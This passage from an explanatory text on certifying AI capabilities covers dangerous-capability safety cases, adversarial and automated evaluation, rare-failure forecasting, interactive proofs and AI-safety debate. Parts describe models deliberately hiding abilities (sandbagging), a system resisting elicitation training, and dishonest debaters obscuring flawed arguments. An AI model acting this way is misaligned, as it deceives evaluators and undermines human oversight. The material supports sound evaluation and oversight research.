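| The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users. | Partly, by comparing its finds with those of other attackers. |

Proxy tasks are necessary because some abilities, such as building a weapon, are too dangerous to test directly. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that supports itself by making money on the internet, where the proxy task is to open an account on a marketplace for small jobs. A system that can't open the account can't earn money there, but it might still earn money by writing software or trading. Failure on a proxy task rules out the harm only if every workable strategy for causing it requires that task or something at least as hard.

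*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (as it was then called), shows how to lay out this reasoning for hacking ability. It starts from the ways a model could increase the risk of cyberattacks and derives proxy tasks from each. It then specifies the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim. A critic can see which part of the argument would fail if, for example, the testers had given the model too few tools.

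The premise about training is hard to establish because training can fail for several reasons. The system may be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated, or the demonstrations may be too few or too similar. The training may also not work well, and a very advanced system might resist it. Taylor and colleagues tested this premise on two models whose hidden ability was known, and the training succeeded. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and both models held back in the same particular way.

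Changes after release are even harder to test, because many of them don't exist yet. Users may write better software around the model, as happened when people discovered that models do better if they reason step by step. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model further. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep monitoring a model's abilities and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but developers can withdraw a model only if they still control the weights.

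The argument depends on all six premises. A certifier who is 95 percent sure of each one can be as little as 70 percent sure that all of them hold, because the six 5 percent doubts may add up to 30 percent. If a premise failed, the conclusion might still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

Clymer and colleagues' main protection against such doubts is a *margin of safety*. The tester also tries easier versions of the dangerous task to find out how far the model is from success. If it can't break into a computer with every defence switched off, small improvements in prompting won't let it break into a bank's computers. But the margin has to be larger than the likely error in elicitation. Better software added 36 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort, so a model scoring 10 points below a danger mark in such a test would have had no real margin.

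A model like OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, falls far short of almost any dangerous ability, but this margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect systems that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that inability arguments will serve mainly for early systems. For later systems, developers would have to show that safeguards prevent the harm or that the system reliably refrains from causing it. The methods for showing either are less well established.

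### When developers cannot rule an ability out

In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer show that a new model fell well below their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent, which could use a browser and run programs, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. In OpenAI's current framework, *High* means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat.

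OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking on August 7, 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached *Critical*, the level above High. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

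Before reaching a final conclusion on whether Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI restricted the model's network access, encrypted its weights and extended monitoring to everything it did as an agent, including in training. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. By September 3, when it released the model, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

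The doubt remained for biology. Astra scored above the indicative mark on three of four tests for High capability, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI kept the High classification as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might still change it.

Even with this precaution, OpenAI still had to claim that Astra lacked some abilities. In the same document, it concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology, a level that requires a model to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or to complete the whole process without people. It based this on Astra staying below the threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses for that level. It also concluded that Astra was below High at improving AI systems. Treating a model as High makes a mistake about High less serious, but the developer still has to argue that the model lacks the abilities that define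 the next level.

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR noted that the assessment depended heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. The most recent automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026 and required a model to design RNA sequences.

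According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of the company's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This avoids forcing uncertain evidence into a yes or no, but it also makes the company's claim harder for an outsider to check, because no single score could refute an overall assessment.

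### A presumption based on training

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, starts from a model's training instead of its test results. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate a model's training operations is to multiply its number of parameters (weights) by its number of training tokens, then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

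A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reducing them. The developer can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, but it has to supply evidence that the model's abilities are limited, which is difficult to prove. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

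Counting operations is useful because neither poor prompting nor sandbagging affects the count. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But the count is only loosely related to any particular ability. McFadyen and colleagues raised scores by about 12 points on two benchmarks without further training, and a company can also find ways to train a better model with the same number of operations. A fixed threshold will therefore exclude some capable models and include some that are well behind the leading ones. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate individual models below it, but individual designation again requires evidence of what the model can do.

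### The case for and against precaution

Safeguards can be worth adding even without proof that a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that releasing such a model without safeguards would cause an expected $1 billion of harm. If safeguards would prevent 80 percent of that harm, they are worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $80 million. They are worth buying for less than that, even though the model is probably harmless. OpenAI's suspicion about Astra's hacking ability turned out to be right less than four weeks after the company announced it. A developer that had waited for proof would have spent those weeks working on the model under weaker security.

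One such case isn't enough to establish how often precaution is justified, and precaution also has drawbacks. Safeguards against biological misuse also block legitimate questions from researchers, and safeguards against hacking can slow down people trying to find and fix flaws before attackers do. OpenAI wants defenders to have access to models like Astra for this reason. Nobody knows whether the 10 percent chance used in the calculation is right, either. If it were 1 percent, the same safeguards would be worth only $8 million.

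Precaution can also weaken the incentive to test whether a model has an ability. Laboratory studies with real participants are slow and expensive, and a developer that has already applied the safeguards gains little by learning that it didn't need them. If developers treat every new model as High, buyers and regulators can't use the classification to tell models apart. A developer that never rules out an ability is sound, because it never wrongly clears a model, but incomplete, because it also fails to clear models that lack the ability.

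How cautious a developer should be depends on whether it can reverse its decision. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can relax the safeguards when better evidence arrives, so the harm from excessive caution is mostly temporary. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards by training the model further. A false claim that the model lacks an ability is then much harder to correct, which justifies a wider margin of safety before publication.

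## Adversarial evaluation: searching for failures

When a certifier tests a good system with random tasks, most of the answers are right and reveal little about where the system fails. In adversarial evaluation, a tester instead looks for failures by choosing each new task based on the system's earlier answers. The tester may be a person or another AI model.

Suppose an office assistant handles 98 percent of requests correctly, and most of its errors involve meetings across time zones. A certifier who sends 100 random requests would expect about two errors. An adversarial tester who also sends 100 requests might notice one time zone error in the first 40, spend the other 60 on that subject, and find 30 more. The tester now knows far more about the weakness, but the test's failure rate of about 30 percent doesn't show how often the assistant fails in ordinary use.

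The tester can correct for this if it picks tasks from a fixed pool with known probabilities. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the plain average over adaptively chosen tests is biased, and that suitable weights remove the bias. For example, if a tester draws half the tests from hard tasks that make up only a tenth of the pool, each hard result counts 0.2 times and each easy one 1.8 times. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds a model's predictions of the answers, which narrows the margin of error for the same number of expert labels. These methods don't work when a person invents a trick question, because nobody knows how likely that person was to think of it.

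### People who try to fool a model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people wrote examples meant to fool a language model and saw its answer at once. Other people then checked whether the model had made a mistake. Researchers could train a better model on the collected examples and start another round. The table shows the first four tasks.

| Task | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
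|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one statement follows from another | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Classify a text as positive, negative or neutral | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Recognise hate speech | 41,255 | 43.9% |

On the first task, models that scored above 90 percent on standard tests scored no higher than 50 percent on examples from the second and third rounds. Kiela and colleagues argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems in critical uses. They also acknowledged that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural examples, and recommended testing on naturally collected examples as well.

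A cheaper method starts with an existing test and removes the examples that a chosen model finds easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen et al., 2021) tried this with 18 models. On one test with three possible answers, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after the strongest model filtered the examples. The models' ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human graders had disagreed, so some of the apparent failures may have been defensible answers.

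### Models that search for failures

AI models can now do most of this work. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", explore the abilities of another, the "subject". The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It discards proposals too similar to existing tasks and tests the subject on the rest. The results go into an archive, which the scientist draws on for its next proposal.

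With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad areas, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

Human reviewers considered 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. Their grades mostly agreed with the automatic ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the automatic grading was slightly too lenient, and the two agreed less on very difficult tasks. The map is therefore least reliable near the limit of the subject's ability, where a certifier needs it most.

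The choice of scientist also affects the map. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2,873 new tasks in 46 areas for the same subject, many of them more abstract than GPT-4o's. Both maps may have been incomplete. After 5,000 rounds, about 20 percent of GPT-4o's proposals were still new.

Later systems give the search more direction. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) arranges abilities in a hierarchy and uses the results so far to decide which to test next, so that a few tests can give an estimate for the whole hierarchy. It relies on one model to write, check and score the tasks, so that model's mistakes can affect every stage. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) also uses a scientist model to propose tasks that could reveal surprising abilities or failures.

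The method of Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, alternates between trying new topics and varying earlier questions. To choose which earlier question to build on, it calculates a score for each one:

score = *E*/*N* + β × √(ln *M* / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of new questions the tester has already derived from that question, and *E* is how many of them the examinee failed. *M* is how many times the search has visited the point where the tester is choosing, and β sets how much the tester values exploration. Suppose *M* is 100 and β is 0.5. A question with 8 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.64, while one with no failures in 2 attempts scores 0.76. The tester tries the second one next, because two attempts are too few to dismiss it.

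Huang and colleagues ran 500 tests on each of 12 models. They repeated part of the experiment with other models as testers. The table shows the average failure rates for two testers.

| Examinee | Tester: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tester: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini had the lowest failure rate when Claude was the tester, but it did clearly worse than GPT-5.2 when Llama was the tester. In searches that started from programming problems, Gemini's failure rate was 20 percent with Claude and 71 percent with Llama. Llama may have found more weaknesses, or it may have written more faulty questions. In a human check of the method's questions, about 94 percent had correct reference answers, so a model that answered every question correctly would still appear to fail about 6 percent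 of the time.

The groups of related failures that the method identifies are more useful to a certifier than the failure rates. The method compares failures at the edge of each group with similar questions that the examinee answered correctly, to find where the weakness ends. One of GPT-5.2's weaknesses concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised kind of spectroscopy. A certifier could exclude that subject from a certificate, or measure how often the model fails on random questions about it.

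### The interrogator in the Turing test

The Turing test is adversarial too, because an interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

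Some of the language models got only background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. The table shows how often interrogators mistook each machine for the person.

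| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore counted both models with the persona as having passed. The undergraduates may have done better than the online workers because they could ask a fellow student about campus life.

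Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions, but they rarely did either. Because interrogators chose their own strategies, the experiment doesn't prove that these approaches would help everyone. Still, a pass against people who mostly made small talk is weak evidence about how the models would do against a trained interrogator. Jones and Bergen suggested recruiting experts, offering rewards and allowing more time.

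Using many more untrained interrogators would not settle the matter. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of all games and in 60 percent of games against a model. The large sample makes these percentages very precise, but they apply only to short chats with ordinary players.

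### When the search stops finding failures

A tester who searches hard and finds no failures can't use the rule of three, because the tests were not a random sample. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the tester finds failures that exist. A certifier can measure this by planting known faults in some systems, much as Taylor and colleagues did with models built to underperform. If the tester finds 18 of 20 planted faults, a search that finds nothing is good evidence against faults of the same kind. It is weaker evidence against faults that nobody thought to plant, and no tester can guarantee finding a small, isolated block of failures among 10¹⁸ inputs.

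More often the search finds some failures, and the certifier wants to know how many kinds it has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, gives a partial answer when all the trials come from the same distribution:

chance that the next trial reveals a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of trials and *n*₁ is the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If 40 kinds have appeared once in 5,000 trials, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 40/5,000, or 0.8 percent. This is because we can treat one of the 5,000 trials, chosen at random, as the next one. It reveals a kind that the other trials missed only if it is one of the 40 whose kind appeared once.

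Even at 0.8 percent per trial, the probability of at least one new kind of failure in the next 100 trials is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. The estimate also doesn't measure the number of undiscovered kinds or their severity. It is consistent with eight kinds that each occur once in 1,000 trials, but also with 8,000 that each occur once in a million.

Software testers face the same problem. Marcel Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many generated inputs to make it crash or reach new parts of its code. But many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme and two colleagues found that the standard estimates seriously understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers.

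An adversarial tester can break the estimate in an even simpler way, by following every new kind of failure with variations until that kind occurs again. No kind will then have appeared exactly once, so the estimate will be zero however many kinds remain undiscovered. The estimate can also mislead when the subject changes. If a tester has found almost all of a model's mistakes in arithmetic, the estimate will be close to zero. That may be accurate for further arithmetic questions, but it doesn't show what will happen when the tester moves on to contract law.

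### Knowledge that a model has not yet shown

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to estimate how much of a model's knowledge hasn't yet appeared in its answers. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against reference sources such as Wikipedia and counted how often each theorem appeared. GPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely, and its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

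To estimate these totals, Li and colleagues used a smoothed version of a related formula. Without the smoothing, the number of new items expected in a second run as long as the first is

*n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − *n*₄ + …

where *n*₂ is the number of items that appeared twice, and so on. If 40 items appeared once, 15 twice, 5 three times and none more often, the formula predicts 40 − 15 + 5, or 30 new items. For longer runs the terms grow quickly and the estimate becomes unstable, so the smoothed version gives the later terms less weight.

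Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. But their totals are for a run 100 times as long as the original, and they could not check those totals this way. The results also changed with the prompt, and clearer instructions brought out more theorems. A model that can name a theorem may be unable to use it, so the totals are only weakly related to mathematical ability.

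### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may behave well in 1,000 tests and still do something dangerous when users send it millions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before anyone had seen them. They measured how likely each request was to produce bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They could calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, even if the model would almost never write that sentence.

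They then looked at how the most dangerous requests got worse as the sample grew. In an invented example, the worst 1 percent of requests each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful sentence, and the worst 0.1 percent have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the requests are ten times rarer. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with each further tenfold step in rarity. The next exponents would be about 2.67 and 1.78, so the worst request in 100,000 would produce the sentence about 1.7 percent of the time. A tester who sent each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly not have seen the harmful sentence.

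The forecasting method fits a line to the ten most dangerous requests in the sample, after converting each probability *p* to −ln(−ln *p*). When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to certify that a risk lies just below a limit. Because each forecast relies on only ten requests, a different sample can also change it noticeably.

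The forecast is valid only if future requests come from the same distribution as the tests, and attackers who learn from their failures will change that distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that a search designed to provoke the behaviour may find a failure so rare that no user would encounter it, or miss a common one because it searched among the wrong kinds of request. A developer can use both methods, but will need different remedies for an ordinary request that causes a failure once in a million attempts and a trick that works every time.

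### Naming the evaluator

Because the results of a search depend so much on the tester, *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) argues that a claim of intelligence is meaningful only if it specifies the evaluator. The paper draws a comparison with a coin toss, which is random enough for someone who can only watch, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land.

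In their definition, an evaluator questions either the model or a source of genuinely correct responses, and may choose each question in the light of earlier answers. It then accepts or rejects what it has questioned as the genuine source. The evaluator's ability to tell them apart is

| P(evaluator accepts the model) − P(evaluator accepts the genuine source) |

If this difference is small, the model has passed for that evaluator. Applied loosely to the Turing test, this definition makes GPT-4.5 easier to distinguish from a person than Llama, although GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's test. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be human in 73 percent of games and the real person in 27 percent, a difference of 46 percentage points. Llama's 56 percent gives a difference of only 12 points. Someone who reversed every verdict in the GPT-4.5 games would have identified the machine 73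 percent of the time.

Murty and colleagues also argue that an evaluator derived directly from a model can't support a claim about that model's intelligence. Lu and colleagues' experiment illustrates the danger. They used GPT-4o both to propose tasks and to attempt them, and a second model proposed kinds of task that GPT-4o had not.

Their position is convincing for any claim based on a failed search. "Nobody found a serious fault" means little until a buyer knows who looked, for how long and with what access. But it goes too far as a rule for all claims about capability. If a model proves a theorem and a proof checker accepts the proof, the model's success doesn't depend on who asked the question. Similarly, a different certifier who sampled randomly from the same task distribution and graded the same way should get about the same success rate.

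Naming the evaluator also doesn't show that the evaluator was good, because almost every system can pass some evaluator. Murty and colleagues recommend giving evaluators more resources as developers put more into their models, but they don't say how much more an evaluator would need. For now, a certifier who wants to show that a search was thorough enough has to rely on evidence such as the share of planted faults the tester found.

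## Interactive proofs and debate

A tester who finds no failures still has to show that the search was good enough. For some questions, a certifier can avoid this problem by asking for evidence that the examinee would be very unlikely to produce if its answer were false. The certifier can be much weaker than the examinee and doesn't have to trust it. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*, with the certifier as the *verifier* and the examinee as the *prover*.

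### Telling two graphs apart

A *graph* is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs G and H are isomorphic by sending the renaming, which the verifier can check line by line. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover has no renaming to send, and the verifier can't rule out every possibility by trying them all, since even 30 points can be renamed in about 2.7 × 10³² ways.

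The verifier can still test the claim that G and H are not isomorphic. It tosses a coin to choose G or H, keeps the result secret, renames the chosen graph's points at random and sends the scrambled graph to the prover. The prover must say which graph it came from. If G and H are not isomorphic, the scrambled graph is isomorphic to only one of them, so a prover that can recognise isomorphic graphs will always be right. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 2^(−*k*), so a prover with a false claim would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

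The verifier has confirmed an ability that it lacks. It couldn't tell where a scrambled graph came from by looking at it, but it could check the prover's reply against its record of the coin toss. The tosses serve as an answer key for the replies, which lets the verifier determine whether the graphs differ, a question for which it had no key. A prover who could see or predict the tosses would pass without having the ability.

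A verifier that follows the rules learns only that the graphs differ, so a prover can demonstrate its skill without revealing its method. However, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that a verifier that cheats, by sending a graph whose origin it doesn't know, may learn something new from the reply.

### How much a prover can prove

Soundness and completeness in an interactive proof allow a small chance of error. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which soundness must hold against every possible prover.

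The theorem IP = PSPACE identifies the questions that have such proofs. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that a prover can settle for a verifier whose computing time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer using memory that grows only polynomially, however long it took. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Searching every continuation might take longer than the age of the universe, but a verifier could check a prover's answer in a conversation of manageable length.

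The theorem assumes that both parties know the question's exact definition and that the verifier can make random choices the prover can't predict. It also allows the prover unlimited computing power, so it guarantees that a strong enough prover could convince the verifier, but not that any existing AI system could. If a system fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false or the system may be too weak.

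The back-and-forth matters too. A prover that sends a single message, as with a machine-checked mathematical proof, can settle only questions whose answers have a reasonably short written proof. Computer scientists believe that these are a much smaller set. (Shieber has read the Turing test as an interactive proof too, but nobody has an exact definition of the property it would prove.)

### Checking that a model is nearly the best of its kind

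Suppose a company trains a model on a large dataset and claims that no model of the same kind would do much better. A buyer needs only a little data to estimate the model's error rate. But an error rate of 15 percent may be excellent for a hard problem and poor for an easy one, and the buyer can't tell which without knowing what the best model would achieve.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, called this task *PAC verification*, after the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. The verifier must accept only a model *h* that satisfies

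error(*h*) ≤ error of the best model in the class + ε

where ε is a small margin. The verifier may be wrong only with a small probability, even if the prover lies.

This is easy for some classes. For example, suppose a lender approves every applicant whose income is above some cutoff. The seller of a model might report that 15 percent of applicants earn less than €30,000 but would repay, and that another 15 percent earn more than €40,000 but would default. A cutoff of €40,000 or less approves all those defaulters, and a higher one rejects all those reliable borrowers, so every cutoff misclassifies at least 15 percent of applicants. The buyer can check the two percentages on a small sample. If the seller's cutoff has an error rate of 16 percent, it is within one percentage point of the best.

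Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models with *d* separate cutoffs, such as one for each of 10,000 towns. Learning the cutoffs takes a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*, but checking the seller's claim takes only about √*d*. For the towns, that means about 10,000 examples to learn and 100 to check, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Checking takes fewer examples because testing whether data match an already specified distribution requires less data than learning the distribution. The guarantee is looser here, since the model's error may be up to twice the best possible error, plus ε, but learning to this looser standard would still take about *d* examples.

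For another class of models, the seller's help barely reduces the number of examples the buyer needs. Each model in the class labels a randomly chosen half of all inputs 0 and the other half 1. If the correct label happens to be 1 for every input, the best model is the one whose 0-labelled inputs come up least often. To confirm that a model is nearly the best, the buyer has to learn how often different inputs come up. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this takes as many examples as learning a model from scratch, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the seller sends.

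Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, showed that about √*d* examples is also the minimum for any protocol that works for every distribution of data, where *d* is a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. A verifier that knows the distribution can use fewer. Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, assumed that every combination of inputs is equally likely and looked for the best rule that uses only a few inputs. Under that assumption, a buyer checking a diagnosis rule based on 5 of 10,000 yes-or-no symptoms needs no more examples than for one based on 5 of 50.

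Passing any of these tests shows only how a model compares with others in the same class. The lender's cutoff was nearly the best possible cutoff, yet it misjudged 16 percent of applicants. A model that also used applicants' debts might have done far better.

### Models that prove their own answers

A developer can also train a model to attach a proof to each answer. Amit, Paradise and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The verifier can easily check that 6 divides both, but it must also confirm that no larger number does. The prover can show this with the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6.

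The researchers trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. The results are in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with added annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

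After training by plain imitation, the model gave correct answers that it could not prove on at least 38 percent of the problems. A certifier who accepts only proved answers will underestimate a model that can solve problems but cannot prove its answers.

No realistic number of tests can rule out a small hidden block of failures in an adding machine, but a user who rejects every unproved answer is safe from such a block, because Amit and colleagues guarantee that no model can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer to any input. How often the model will produce a proof is still an average-case property, which the developer has to measure by sampling.

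This approach needs a verifier designed for the task, and most tasks don't have one. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore studied neural-network verifiers that learn how to question a prover from labelled examples. In their running example, a weaker but trusted model questions a stronger one to find out whether its code does what the customer asked. The weaker model might also show parts of the code to a second model that can't communicate with the first, like a detective interviewing suspects separately. In theory, two separated provers allow a verifier to settle even harder questions than those in PSPACE.

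With a learned verifier, the certifier loses the guarantee for every input. A verifier that resists deception on its training examples may still have weaknesses that a stronger prover can find. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish between training the verifier to be right on average and training it to do well in the worst case. Only the worst-case standard resembles soundness, and checking a finite set of examples can't confirm that a verifier meets it.

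### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed using two competing AI systems as provers. One system gives an answer and the other disputes it. They take turns narrowing the disagreement to a point small enough for a person to settle, and the system that is right about that point wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The reviewing system claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which depends on a library, arguing that the library's documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The human judge only has to look up the version number.

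Chess illustrates the theoretical argument for debate. Suppose a system claims that White can force checkmate within ten moves. With 30 possible moves at each turn, the game could continue in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways. A judge can't examine them all, but can have one debater play White and the other play Black, then look at the final position. A perfect White player will checkmate within ten moves if the claim is true, and a perfect Black player will prevent this if it is false. One line of play is enough because each debater picks the moves most damaging to the other's case. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

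IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover is enough to convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the known method translates the question into equations between polynomials, and nobody can do that for a question like whether a summary is fair. In a debate, the judge only has to correctly answer the last small question the debaters disagree on.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the idea to a certifier choosing the better of two black-box models. Two provers advise the certifier, and at least one is honest, but the certifier doesn't know which. One prover states how many inputs the models disagree on, and how many of those lie in each half of the input space. If a count is wrong, the other prover points to a half with a wrong count. They split that half and repeat the process until a single input remains, which the certifier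 can check. Once the certifier knows the number of disagreements, the same kind of dispute lets it draw random examples of them and find out which model is right more often. The certifier needs the correct answer to only one question, which it uses to catch a prover that lies about correct answers.

This could have exposed the adding machine with the hidden block of failures, which a certifier working alone would probably miss. Given a flawless machine for comparison and an honest prover that knows where the block is, the certifier can reach a disputed input by halving the set of 10¹⁸ possible inputs about 60 times. But someone must first find the block, and Canetti and colleagues proved that, in general, a prover without prior knowledge of the models must make a number of queries that grows exponentially with input length.

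### Flaws that nobody can find

Unlike perfect debaters, real ones can't find every flaw in an argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the resulting problem, *obfuscated arguments*, which had arisen in experiments. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many parts, one of which must be false, but neither side can tell which.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so both sides know that one of the claims is false. To win, the opponent has to pick the range that contains a factor, which would require factoring the number, and no known method for ordinary computers does that fast enough. The opponent will almost certainly pick a range without a factor and appear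 to lose.

One remedy is to make the debater write out its whole argument in a form a person could check, but this gives up most of the advantage of narrowing a dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have the opponent, now called the *estimator*, give a probability that each part of the argument is true, rather than find the flaw. The *prover* then picks a part and claims that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the error if it is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if it is wrong.

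In a small version with ten parts, one of which is false, the estimator gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random and claims that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the part is true and loses 0.9 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can therefore confidently reject the conclusion without knowing which part is false, and the prover can't exploit that uncertainty.

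The prover and the estimator repeat this on the part the prover picked, with larger rewards at each level, until a human judges the last part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers deserve, using not much more computing power than the prover. They also proved that an honest prover can always earn at least a fixed reward if it knows the answer to every part and its argument is *stable*.

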